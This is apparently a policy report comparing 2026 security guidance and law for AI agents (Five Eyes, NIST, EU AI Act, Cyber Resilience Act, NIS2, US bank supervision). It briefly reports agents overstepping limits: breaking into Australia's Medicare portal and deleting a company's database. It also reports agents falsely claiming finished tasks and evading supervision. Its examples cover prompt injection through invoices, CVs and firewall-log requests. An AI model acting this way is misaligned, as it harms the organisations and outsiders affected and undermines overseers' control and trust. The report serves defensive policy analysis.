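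The agencies stress least privilege but don't otherwise rank the practices, and they rarely give numbers. A company could adopt 50 of the less demanding ones, such as "do-not-do" rules in the standing instructions, and truthfully say that it follows much of the guide. The practices in the "easy to check" column deserve priority, because ordinary software enforces them regardless of the model's output.

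Some of the guide's weaker recommendations have agents check other agents. It suggests that a second agent vet new tasks and that redundant agents validate each other's outputs. It also recommends that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, with a person added when the stakes are high. But attacks that work on one model often work on another, so two agents that read the same poisoned invoice may both approve it. A second agent would be more useful if it saw only the proposed payment and the supplier register, though a fixed rule could compare them more reliably and at almost no cost.

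The advice on human approval is better. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and a person should review any request to delete logs before it goes ahead. The second rule would probably have stopped the insider who got the update agent to clean up the firewall logs. But the guide sets no limit on how many requests one person should handle, so approval fatigue remains a problem.

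### What the agencies think of current tests

The agencies write that results from today's tests can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real deployments, which can make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". This is hard to reconcile with their recommendation to use continuous evaluation to decide when an agent should get more access. It is also too pessimistic about limits outside the model, because an assessor can test those with a script.

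They suggest System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering approach that looks for dangerous interactions between parts as well as broken parts. An engineer starts from a loss the company wants to avoid, such as paying a false invoice. She then maps who or what can approve, delay or block a payment, and looks for circumstances in which taking or not taking one of those actions would cause the loss.

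In the guide's procurement story, an engineer using STPA might notice that other agents accept the procurement agent's approval without checking it. Reviewing each part alone would miss this problem because no part has failed. STPA depends on the engineer's imagination and has no pass mark, but a company can apply it before running the agent.

### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies give their strictest advice in their introduction, where they say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never grant an agent broad or unrestricted access. But they open that introduction by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and "support mission-critical capabilities".

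The two statements are compatible because one describes what organisations do and the other what they should do. But together they imply that some operators of critical systems already use agents in ways the agencies advise against. The agencies don't give those operators the guidance they need on whether to withdraw the agents.

Other passages seem to be written for riskier uses. The agencies recommend temporary credentials for high-impact actions, extra approval for high-stakes ones, and tests of whether agents can evade safeguards in sensitive systems. In their conclusion, they advise organisations to *begin* with low-risk tasks, which is much weaker than limiting agents to those tasks. A hospital could cite the introduction to keep an agent away from patient records, while its supplier could cite the conclusion to support a phased roll-out that eventually gives the agent access to them.

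The guide doesn't define "low-risk" either, although it recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. By those measures, the invoice agent isn't low-risk if it can release payments, since a payment to a criminal is hard to reverse. A version that only compares the invoice with the contract and drafts a note for the clerk would be much safer. But it still reads confidential contracts, so a strict reader of the guide would reject it too. Nearly all office tasks worth giving to an agent involve some sensitive information, so many companies will probably ignore the rule.

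The caution behind this rule is justified because persistent attackers succeed against even the most resistant models, and restricting an agent to unimportant tasks limits the damage when every other defence fails. The strict rule is a sensible default for a company that can't enforce limits outside the model. Other companies would find it easier to apply a rule based on the worst thing the agent could do than one based on how sensitive its task is. For instance, a company might let an agent read contracts if the agent can't send anything outside the company or move money.

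The agencies come close to this view at the end, where they ask organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They give no criterion for judging when that has happened. They also suggest simplifying or dropping a low-value process instead of automating it, an option vendors seldom mention.

### NIST asks for evidence

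NIST began its 2026 work on agents with the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which CAISI issued on 8 January. The request has 24 questions for developers, users and security researchers. It describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions".

CAISI left aside the flaws that agents share with other software and concentrated on three kinds of risk that come from the model:

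- attacks through hostile data, either during training or, as with indirect prompt injection, while the agent is working
- models in which someone has deliberately planted a backdoor
- models that nobody has compromised but that still threaten security, for example by exploiting a loophole in their goal

The third kind covers much of what happened at PocketOS. By including it, CAISI treated agent security as more than protection against attacks.

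CAISI asked only about agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and it excluded chatbots and retrieval systems that don't act autonomously. Like the limits on NIST's identity project, this scope might leave out an assistant such as the one in the EchoLeak case.

Several of CAISI's questions concerned matters on which companies have little guidance. It asked how much progress anyone has made in undoing an agent's unwanted actions, and how to manage an agent's dealings with people who aren't its users, such as the supplier who receives an email from the invoice agent. It also asked which established security practices may not suit agents.

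Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. Commenters also widely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting, a position between the two sides of the dispute over separate standards. They wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

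This agreement is weak evidence of how serious the threats are, because people chose whether to respond, and those who see no problem with agent security had little reason to. It is better evidence that the people who build, use and study agents want practical instructions, since they asked NIST for them.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched a wider programme on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three pillars: industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols that a community develops and maintains, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative is a plan of work with no requirements for companies, and the announcement gave no date for a finished standard.

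Its main aim is adoption. NIST wants people to use agents with confidence and agents from different makers to work together, and it speaks of "cementing U.S. dominance" in the technology. Security supports these aims, because people are less likely to use agents they don't trust, but it can also conflict with them. A common protocol makes it easier to connect the invoice agent to more tools, and each new tool is another way for hostile text to reach the agent.

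Letting industry lead has a similar trade-off. Companies that build agents know best what is technically feasible, and they are more likely to follow a standard they helped write. They also have reason to resist any requirement that would make their products slower or harder to sell.

The law firm Pillsbury (2026), which advises clients on NIST's work, points out that the agency's frameworks aren't binding but often influence procurement, supervision and industry practice. A bank could face pressure to follow a NIST document on agents long before any law mentions it, because a customer asks about it or a supervisor treats it as good practice. In April, CAISI planned listening sessions on barriers to AI adoption in financial services, health care and education.

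CAISI has since changed its name. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

### The overlays, and a missing draft

The most useful NIST document for an assessor would be a control overlay for agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is the web page of a project to write overlays for several kinds of AI system, including single agents and groups of agents. Until 20 October 2026, NIST called the project COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems). Documents issued before then still use the old name, so anyone searching for the project has to try both.

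In a draft outline from January 2026, NIST (2026) explained how it would build the overlays.

1. The authors assume that the organisation already applies the moderate baseline of SP 800-53.
2. They take attacks from NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, a catalogue of ways to attack AI models, and match each attack with controls that could counter it.
3. They adapt those controls to a particular use, for example by filling in blanks, changing the wording or adding technical advice.

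The outline provides a form for each control. The right-hand column below shows the form completed for the invoice agent, using the AC-3 enhancement that requires two people to authorise an action. This entry illustrates what an overlay for agents could contain; NIST hasn't published it.

| Field in the outline | Possible entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Control | AC-3(2), dual authorisation |
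| In the moderate baseline? | No |
| Life-cycle phase | Continuous |
| Assumption | The company already enforces ordinary access permissions (AC-3) |
| Blank to fill in | Payments above €20,000 and changes to a supplier's bank account |
| Added advice | Both approvals must come from people, outside the agent's session |
| Related attack | Indirect prompt injection |

An entry like this would do much of what critics of the general frameworks want, and an assessor could test it in minutes.

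The January outline deals only with predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts when a machine will break down. Its provisional list of about 60 controls and enhancements suits that purpose, but NIST can't reuse it unchanged for agents. The list includes nothing from the identification and authentication family. It does include an enhancement of SI-10 that restricts inputs to trusted sources, which is sensible for factory sensors but would stop the invoice agent from reading most invoices.

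NIST's advice on least privilege would also have to change for agents. The outline is meant to ensure that only the right people and programs can use the model, but a company using an agent also has to worry about what the agent can access.

An overlay that matches controls only to a list of attacks could also miss the third kind of risk in CAISI's request, which involves no attacker. Some controls would still help, but the overlay would need to draw on more than the taxonomy to cover such cases properly.

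NIST planned five volumes and put agents last, after predictive AI, generative AI and advice for AI developers. The schedule then changed more than once.

| When | NIST's plan |
|---|---|
| Early plan, before the first draft | A first draft in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025 |
| January 2026 | Drafts of the introduction and the predictive AI volume by June 2026, the other drafts during 2026 and 2027, and final versions of all five in 2027 if resources allow |
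| May 2026 | A predictive AI draft in the summer, an agent draft in late summer or early autumn, and final versions by 2027 |

Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk management group, gave the May dates, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). She said NIST was issuing drafts one after another because organisations were already adopting AI, and conceded that its standards can't keep up with the technology.

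Early autumn passed, and the project page still showed no agent draft. NIST last updated the page on 20 October, and on 2 December the page still listed both agent overlays as proposed use cases. The only overlay text available to download there was the January outline on predictive AI. NIST could have released an agent draft without mentioning it on the page, but that seems unlikely because NIST wants public comments on it.

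Even a finished overlay would be optional, since NIST tells organisations they can use as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as they like. An overlay would still be much easier to enforce than the Five Eyes guide, because assessors already have methods for testing SP 800-53 controls. A customer could name the overlay in a contract and have an assessor check whether the supplier complies.

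### A new catalogue of attacks

The delay may be partly because NIST had to update the taxonomy the overlays depend on. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that concentrates on attacks against agents and indexes them separately. The public can comment until 18 December.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes ways to limit the attacks and includes a glossary. Hamin presents the document as a common language for later standards and practice guides.

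Common terms for attacks help buyers compare suppliers. If one supplier reports tests for "agent hijacking" and another for "indirect prompt injection", a buyer may not realise that the tests overlap. With an index of attacks, the buyer could ask both suppliers for results on the same entries. But a taxonomy does not set an acceptable success rate for attacks, so a supplier could use it as intended, testing every entry, and still fail most of the tests.

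NIST also plans to examine how organisations should log and monitor AI systems, according to MeriTalk, and may update SP 800-92, its guidance on managing logs, as a result. A new group in its AI consortium will discuss the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents. NIST has been quicker with two less formal documents, the October practices for handling incidents and the ten identity tenets. The tenets include the judgement that "guardrails alone are insufficient", Biometric Update reports.

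### OWASP and MITRE's lists of threats

OWASP and MITRE publish lists of threats that security teams can use now. OWASP has a Top 10 for Agentic Applications and an older list for LLM applications, and MITRE ATLAS catalogues ways of attacking AI systems. A company planning to deploy the invoice agent could check each entry in either list to see whether the attack could happen and what would stop it. The lists help most at this stage, when a team might otherwise think of stolen passwords but overlook the comments field on an invoice.

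The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend OWASP's and MITRE's work for threat modelling and describe it as an up-to-date source on agent risks. Later in the same guide, they write that OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications and MITRE's ATLAS focus on flaws in LLMs and may miss attacks unique to agents. The two statements differ partly because OWASP has two lists. The criticism names the older one, and the list for agents appears only in the guide's further reading. A company that follows the advice should therefore check that it is using the list for agents.

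Neither organisation's list sets requirements that an auditor could certify a company against. A vendor may advertise that its product "covers the OWASP Top 10", but this could mean anything from a limit enforced outside the model to a filter that only stops last year's attacks. A buyer should ask the vendor for the test it used for each entry. A top ten also leaves out lower-ranked risks, and one of these could be the most serious threat to a company with unusual tools.

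### Standards and frameworks outside the US

ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and computing, has published EN 304 223, which sets baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems. The Five Eyes agencies list it as further reading, together with a British code of practice for the cyber security of AI. The ETSI standard is more useful to an assessor than a threat list because it contains requirements. But these apply to AI systems in general, so the assessor still has to work out what each one means for an agent's tools and permissions.

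Singapore issued a model governance framework specifically for agentic AI in January 2026, about four months before the Five Eyes guide. But companies that want a certificate still have to rely on general standards such as ISO/IEC 42001.

### What an assessor can check

The table compares the documents as they stood in early December 2026.

| Document | Date | Binding or voluntary | Agent-specific threats covered | Can an assessor check compliance? |
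|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's request for information | 8 January 2026 | Neither, since it only asks questions | Hostile data, backdoors, harmful behaviour without an attacker | No |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | 17 February 2026 | Neither, since it is a programme of work | None in detail | No |
| Five Eyes guide | May 2026 | Voluntary | Excessive access, injection, malicious tools, failures that spread, unintended behaviour | In part: many technical limits, but few of the practices that depend on the model's judgement |
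| Key Practices for incidents | 16 October 2026 | Voluntary | Significant actions that nobody instructed | In part, through drills and records |
| Ten identity tenets | 27 October 2026 | Voluntary | Impersonation, excessive access, stolen credentials, confused deputies | In part, though current technology doesn't fully meet them all |
| NIST's attack taxonomy | Draft of 9 November 2026 | Voluntary | Attacks on agents | No, it supplies terms and describes defences |
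| NIST's agent overlay | No draft on the project page | Voluntary | Planned for single agents and groups of agents | Yes, once NIST publishes it |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 2026 edition | Voluntary | Threats to agent applications | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Updated over time | Voluntary | Mainly flaws in LLMs, according to the Five Eyes agencies | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Version 2.1.1 | Voluntary | AI systems in general | In part, after interpretation for agents |

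## How far does European Union law cover the security of agents?

Most official guidance on agents is voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it classifies AI systems by purpose, so its main security duties cover only some agents. The Act does not define "agent", but Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that agents count as AI systems under the Act because they infer from their input how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments".

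### Two agents with the same tools

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The second is when the system is meant for a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, border control or the management of critical infrastructure.

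Suppose a company buys two agents that run on the same LLM and have the same tools for reading documents, searching a database and sending email. One screens job applicants and the other checks invoices. The AI Act calls the company that develops and sells such a system the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

| | Recruitment agent | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Reads CVs, ranks applicants, drafts rejections | Reads invoices, compares them with contracts, sends payments for approval |
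| Does Annex III list its purpose? | Yes, under employment | No |
| Duties on human oversight and cybersecurity (Articles 14 and 15) | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | No |
| Assessment before sale | The provider assesses its own compliance and registers the system in an EU database | None |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | If it chats with applicants | If it corresponds with suppliers' staff |
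| Data protection law (GDPR) | Yes, including limits on fully automated decisions | Yes, if the invoices or emails contain personal data |

Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can require an outside assessor. The recruitment agent could therefore go on sale without anyone independent having tested it against attacks.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would keep a recruitment system in the high-risk class even if a recruiter makes the final decision or several agents split the work. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the draft treats human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems, not as grounds for exempting them. Another firm, Freshfields, reports that the draft assesses a multi-agent system as a whole, for example one in which separate agents extract skills from CVs, score them and write to applicants.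 A genuinely separate component that does only preparatory work, such as converting files to text, could stay outside the high-risk class.

The invoice agent can also become high-risk after the company has bought it. If a manager has it rank job applicants, the company has changed its purpose and takes on the provider's duties. This is a problem for vendors of general-purpose agents, who can't predict how customers will use them. Nannini and colleagues advise these vendors to block high-risk uses in both the contract and the software, or to design for the strictest rules that could foreseeably apply.

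Classifying systems by purpose suits the Act's aim of protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An unfair rejection harms an applicant who has no say over the software, while a company that pays a false invoice mostly harms itself. But purpose is a poor guide to security risk. OpenAI's agent was researching public spending on medicine when it broke into Australia's Medicare portal, and Annex III doesn't list that purpose. The agent was dangerous to outsiders because it could reach the internet and exploit weaknesses there.

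### Human oversight over many steps

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, and intervene or stop it. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

This is fairly simple for a program that gives a recruiter one score per applicant, but an agent may take dozens of steps before she sees a shortlist. If it drops every applicant whose CV it can't open, the shortlist will look complete, and she won't know that anything needs correcting.

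Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every step. Nannini and colleagues argue that the provider's risk assessment should determine which actions wait for approval. Reviewing an irreversible action afterwards isn't enough if the remaining risk to people would be unacceptable. Rejection emails to job applicants are well suited to approval in advance. To avoid long delays, Nannini and colleagues suggest pausing only the steps that depend on the decision. The agent could then continue arranging interviews with other applicants while a rejection waits.

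Approval is a weak safeguard if the recruiter approves nearly everything. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that an overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures she couldn't realistically have prevented. The experiments on approval prompts suggest this is a serious concern.

An agent's training may also have rewarded it for getting around supervision, so an instruction to respect the recruiter's decisions may not work. Nannini and colleagues therefore want oversight to rely on constraints outside the model. They also want logs to record the actual state of the company's systems, because agents in one study reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. The Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which would have preserved records throughout the 97 days between the Medicare breach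 and its announcement.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives, and providers must state accuracy levels in the instructions. An agent's accuracy at each step can overstate how reliably it completes a whole task. If it gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all ten right only about 82% of the time. Providers also cannot test every sequence of actions, because with k tools and n steps there are up to k^n sequences, or a million for ten tools and six steps.

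Robustness means coping with errors and faults. Article 15 also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale, where biased outputs influence later inputs. A recruitment agent that saves notes on rejected applicants could create such a loop by using its past judgements as evidence. It is unclear whether this counts as learning, since the model doesn't change.

The article's cybersecurity provisions require high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. They mention poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. They don't mention prompt injection, but a CV with hidden text telling the agent to approve the applicant clearly fits the second category.

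Nannini and colleagues interpret this as a duty to enforce restrictions outside the model. They dismiss an instruction such as "do not delete files" as "a natural language suggestion". Their advice is sound engineering, but the article requires only that security measures be appropriate to the circumstances and risks. A provider could claim that an injection filter is appropriate, and a regulator would have to prove otherwise.

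Outside limits also protect the recruitment agent less than the invoice agent. They can stop it from emailing applicants' files to a stranger, but they can't stop hidden text from improving an applicant's rank, because ranking is the agent's job. The provider would have to test how often such text works and have someone check the rankings against the CVs.

### Changes after the assessment

A provider has to reassess a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Nannini and colleagues think that an agent's choice among documented tools doesn't count if the provider tested for it, but retraining the model on new data might. The hardest case is gradual drift, because no single event marks the change. For example, an agent may accumulate notes or find new ways to combine its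 tools.

They recommend saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, and comparing its behaviour with that of the assessed version. Tools that the agent finds while working are harder to manage. The Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, but a provider can't have one with a supplier whose tool the agent has just picked from a public registry.

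Nannini and colleagues also conclude that providers who can't trace this drift can't currently sell high-risk agents in the EU. This was wrong even when they published the paper in April 2026, because the requirements they rely on were not due to apply until that August. The EU has since postponed them.

### The dates after the Omnibus

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The table lists the new dates for high-risk systems, taken from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and other dates that matter for agents.

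| Duties | Apply from | Do they cover the two agents? |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model rules | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement a year later | Only the model that both agents use |
| Transparency (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Both, if they deal directly with people |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | The recruitment agent |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Neither |

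A grace period could delay the duties further. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. If the provider of the recruitment agent sells it before December 2027 and later replaces the underlying model, it may be unclear whether the exemption has ended. A buyer who wants the protections of Articles 14 and 15 sooner will have to put them in the contract.

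### Rules for the models underneath

Article 53 of the Act covers training data, copyright and technical documentation for general-purpose models. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", a class that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must evaluate their models, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The AI Office, which oversees these rules for the Commission, has said that a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether it belongs in this class.

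These duties help both agents if they run on such a model. Attack tests may lead the provider to make the model more resistant to injection, and the provider must give the company that builds an agent documentation on the model's limitations. But Article 55's cybersecurity duty protects the model and its physical infrastructure, for example against theft. It doesn't govern the access that a company gives its invoice agent.

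Enforcement may also be limited. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models on 2 August 2026 and has a 36-person unit to evaluate them. That unit may not have tested the model a company uses, and is even less likely to have tested an agent the company has built on that model.

### What the draft standards are likely to cover

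Articles 14 and 15 are general, and European standards are meant to supply the detail. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing them at the Commission's request. The draft prEN 18282 covers cybersecurity. The first part of prEN 18229 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the second covers accuracy and robustness.

Nannini and colleagues find that the drafts substantively address only two of five categories of threat to agents. They take the categories from a survey of attacks by Kim and others.

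| Category | Example | Do the drafts address it, according to Nannini and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | A CV contains hidden instructions | Yes |
| Autonomous hacking and tool abuse | An agent uses its email tool to send out private files | Yes, through privilege management |
| Threats between agents and in their protocols | One agent passes false instructions to another | No |
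| Interface and environment risks | A web page misleads an agent that operates a browser | No |
| Governance and autonomy | An agent pursues its goal in a way that evades oversight | No |

Nannini and colleagues call the second area covered "privilege management", and matching it to tool abuse is an interpretation. The count is more a forecast than a measurement, because the draft standards were confidential. They worked mainly from the drafts' public scope and from what any standard for Articles 14 and 15 would logically have to include, and didn't compare the clauses with a list of attacks.

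The paper's own analysis also gives a reason to doubt the third "No" in the table. It argues that prEN 18229 must deal with agents that evade oversight, a risk that belongs under governance and autonomy. A safer conclusion is that the drafts should cover two categories fairly well and part of another. The gaps the paper identifies are still important: delegation between agents, memory that builds up over many sessions, and tools that an agent discovers while working. Earlier experiments found practical attacks on delegation and memory, and tool discovery makes it difficult to keep an approved list of tools.

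In April 2026, prEN 18282 and both parts of prEN 18229 were working drafts that had not gone out for public comment. CEN and CENELEC aimed to complete the standards in the last quarter of 2026, and planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote. Even after publication, providers can't rely on the legal presumption of compliance until the Official Journal lists the standards. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't give that presumption.

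### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements" on the EU market, including software sold separately from hardware, if their use involves a connection to a device or network. It therefore applies to a coding agent that customers install, whether or not the AI Act treats it as high-risk. Makers must build in security, handle vulnerabilities and supply a software bill of materials (SBOM). Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. The remaining requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

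The Cyber Resilience Act may not cover an agent that customers use purely as a web service, and it does not cover one that a company builds for itself and never puts on the market. The invoice agent could therefore fall outside the AI Act's security duties because of its purpose, and outside the Cyber Resilience Act because of how the vendor delivers it.

Of the 41 standards planned for this law, 26 cover specific kinds of product, such as browsers and password managers, but none covers AI agents. The group drafting the browser standard decided to exclude browsers with agent functions because it thought the technology was too new to standardise. Agent makers will have to use general standards on subjects such as authentication and encryption, which don't address prompt injection. Thirteen of those general standards are due on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the full requirements apply.

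Nannini and colleagues point out that a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements too. A maker that relies on this rule must also show in its declaration of conformity that the product reaches the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act, so it can't deal only with conventional flaws and ignore injection.

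The law is also limited to security against attack. An agent with no known vulnerability could still delete a customer's database while trying to finish a task, as happened at PocketOS. Nannini and colleagues find that no EU law requires makers to prevent such harm before they sell an agent that is only software and isn't high-risk.

### NIS2

The NIS2 Directive applies to organisations it classes as essential or important entities, in sectors such as energy, transport and health care. They must manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Each member state writes these duties into its own law. For banks, DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for finance, takes precedence.

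NIS2 applies based on who uses the agent, so it covers the invoice agent at an electricity company even though the AI Act's high-risk duties don't. Its definition of an incident also suits agents because it includes events that compromise the availability, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, even without an attacker. If an agent deletes a hospital's records by mistake and the effects are serious, the hospital may have to report it. But NIS2 doesn't specify where to put a permission check or how to test an agent against hidden instructions.

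### Has the Commission issued guidance on agents?

The Commission has mentioned agents but has not issued guidelines specifically on them. The law firm PLMJ's list of the Commission's AI Act guidelines up to mid-2026 includes none on agents, and Nannini and colleagues report that the AI Office described its thinking on the subject as "only preliminary". The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification do address agents, but they are not legally binding and cover only which systems are high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, say that guidance on how to comply will follow. The Commission was due to publish the classification guidelines by 2 February 2026, but they were still a draft when the Omnibus appeared in July.

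Two more documents followed in November 2026. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) describes the Commission's transparency guidelines, which explain when people must be told that they are dealing with AI. The guidelines may affect how the invoice agent signs its emails, but they don't make the agent harder to hijack. The Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act with rules for software that concludes contracts for consumers. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), consumers could choose to confirm every contract, none, or only some, such as those above a certain price. The proposal is consumer law and would not cover a company's own invoice agent.

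More practical advice came from Spain's data protection authority, which published 71 pages on agents and the GDPR in February 2026. Nannini and colleagues report that it adopted a version of Meta's Rule of Two to decide when an agent needs human oversight. The recruitment agent has all three of the rule's risky properties if it reads strangers' CVs, searches personnel files and sends rejections. A company in Spain would therefore have good reason to put a person in charge of those rejections now, before the AI Act requires human oversight in December 2027.

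## What do financial regulators expect of banks that use agents?

Supervisors can inspect banks' systems and order changes, but the clearest US statement on agents so far excludes agentic AI from guidance on model risk. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the three federal agencies that supervise banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. A footnote in the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, leaves out generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

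### What model risk management involves

Banks use models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default or a payment is to be fraudulent. Model risk is the risk of losing money because an estimate was wrong or was used for the wrong purpose. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, traces the 2011 guidance on this risk to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together in extreme markets.

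To manage this risk, a bank validates a model, usually before first using it, and monitors it afterwards. If a model estimates each payment's chance of fraud, for example, validators examine its design and data, then compare its estimates with what happened. Of 1,000 payments given a 10% chance, about 100 should turn out to be fraudulent. The bank also needs what the agencies call "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence to get it changed.

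An agent makes each of these steps harder.

| Step | With a fraud score | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the design | Experts examine the data, assumptions and method | The bank rarely knows how the developer trained the LLM, and the design doesn't fix the agent's steps |
| Comparison with outcomes | Validators check scores against confirmed fraud | A correct decision can hide a bad process, such as opening files the agent had no reason to read |
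| Monitoring | Staff watch for a rising error rate | A supplier can change the model or a tool overnight |
| Effective challenge | An independent expert repeats the calculation | The same case may produce different steps, and the expert also needs to understand prompt injection |

The guidance covers methods that turn data into "quantitative estimates". An agent that reads a case file and releases a payment takes an action rather than producing an estimate, so the guidance would have fitted it poorly even without the footnote.

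Model risk management is also separate from cyber security, because it deals with models that give wrong answers or that people misuse. If a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice, the bank needs permission checks and network limits, which the guidance doesn't set out for any kind of model. Including agents in the guidance might have led more banks to measure how often their agents make mistakes, but it wouldn't have helped them decide where to enforce a payment limit.

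### What the exclusion changes

Agents are still subject to supervision despite the exclusion. According to the same footnote, a bank's wider risk management and governance should guide its controls for anything the guidance leaves out. *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, concludes that agents remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general.

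Those expectations include the agencies' 2023 guidance on managing suppliers and their standards for protecting customer information. A separate US rule requires banks to notify their supervisor within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer-security incident has occurred. The incident doesn't have to involve an attacker, so the rule could apply if an agent deleted records a bank needs to process payments.

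Even if the guidance covered agents, it wouldn't create an enforceable duty. The agencies state that non-compliance with it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) limits this assurance to non-compliance "alone". Supervisors can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice.

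The 2011 guidance was not formally binding, but it was much more specific. It called for a review of each model at least once a year, while the new text sets no interval. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the old text also covered in detail how to keep validators separate from developers. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so many smaller banks would have had little reason to apply it to agents anyway.

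The American Banker piece accepts that the old framework suited LLMs badly but criticises the agencies for removing it without a replacement. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its agents, so bankers have to work out acceptable answers for themselves. The piece also raises a concern about chains of agents, in which no one is clearly responsible for an error that passes from one agent to the next.

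Its legal argument is weaker. It notes that the US Government Accountability Office found the 2011 guidance to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and treats this as a sign that such guidance carries full supervisory weight. But that act covers which texts agencies must submit to Congress, so the finding doesn't make guidance binding on banks.

American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the exclusion is justified because the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework. That is a good reason to avoid prescribing particular products, but the agencies could still have asked banks to name an owner for each agent and have a way to shut it down.

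### The promised request for information

In April, the agencies said they would soon issue a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. It doesn't appear to have been published by early December.

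The FDIC has issued a separate request about how it examines banks' IT. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the request mentions agentic AI as part of a changing threat landscape. The FDIC asks how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption of new technology from well-controlled experiments, and how they should assess banks' response to AI threats. The answers may improve inspections, but they won't fill the gap that the three agencies left in April.

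Supervisors were already asking banks about agents in private. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, described questions from all three agencies. The agencies reportedly asked what limits banks place on agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether banks can audit the agents' decisions and how they would shut the agents down. The agencies declined to comment. If the report is right, large banks already have to answer questions about agents without a published standard for judging their answers.

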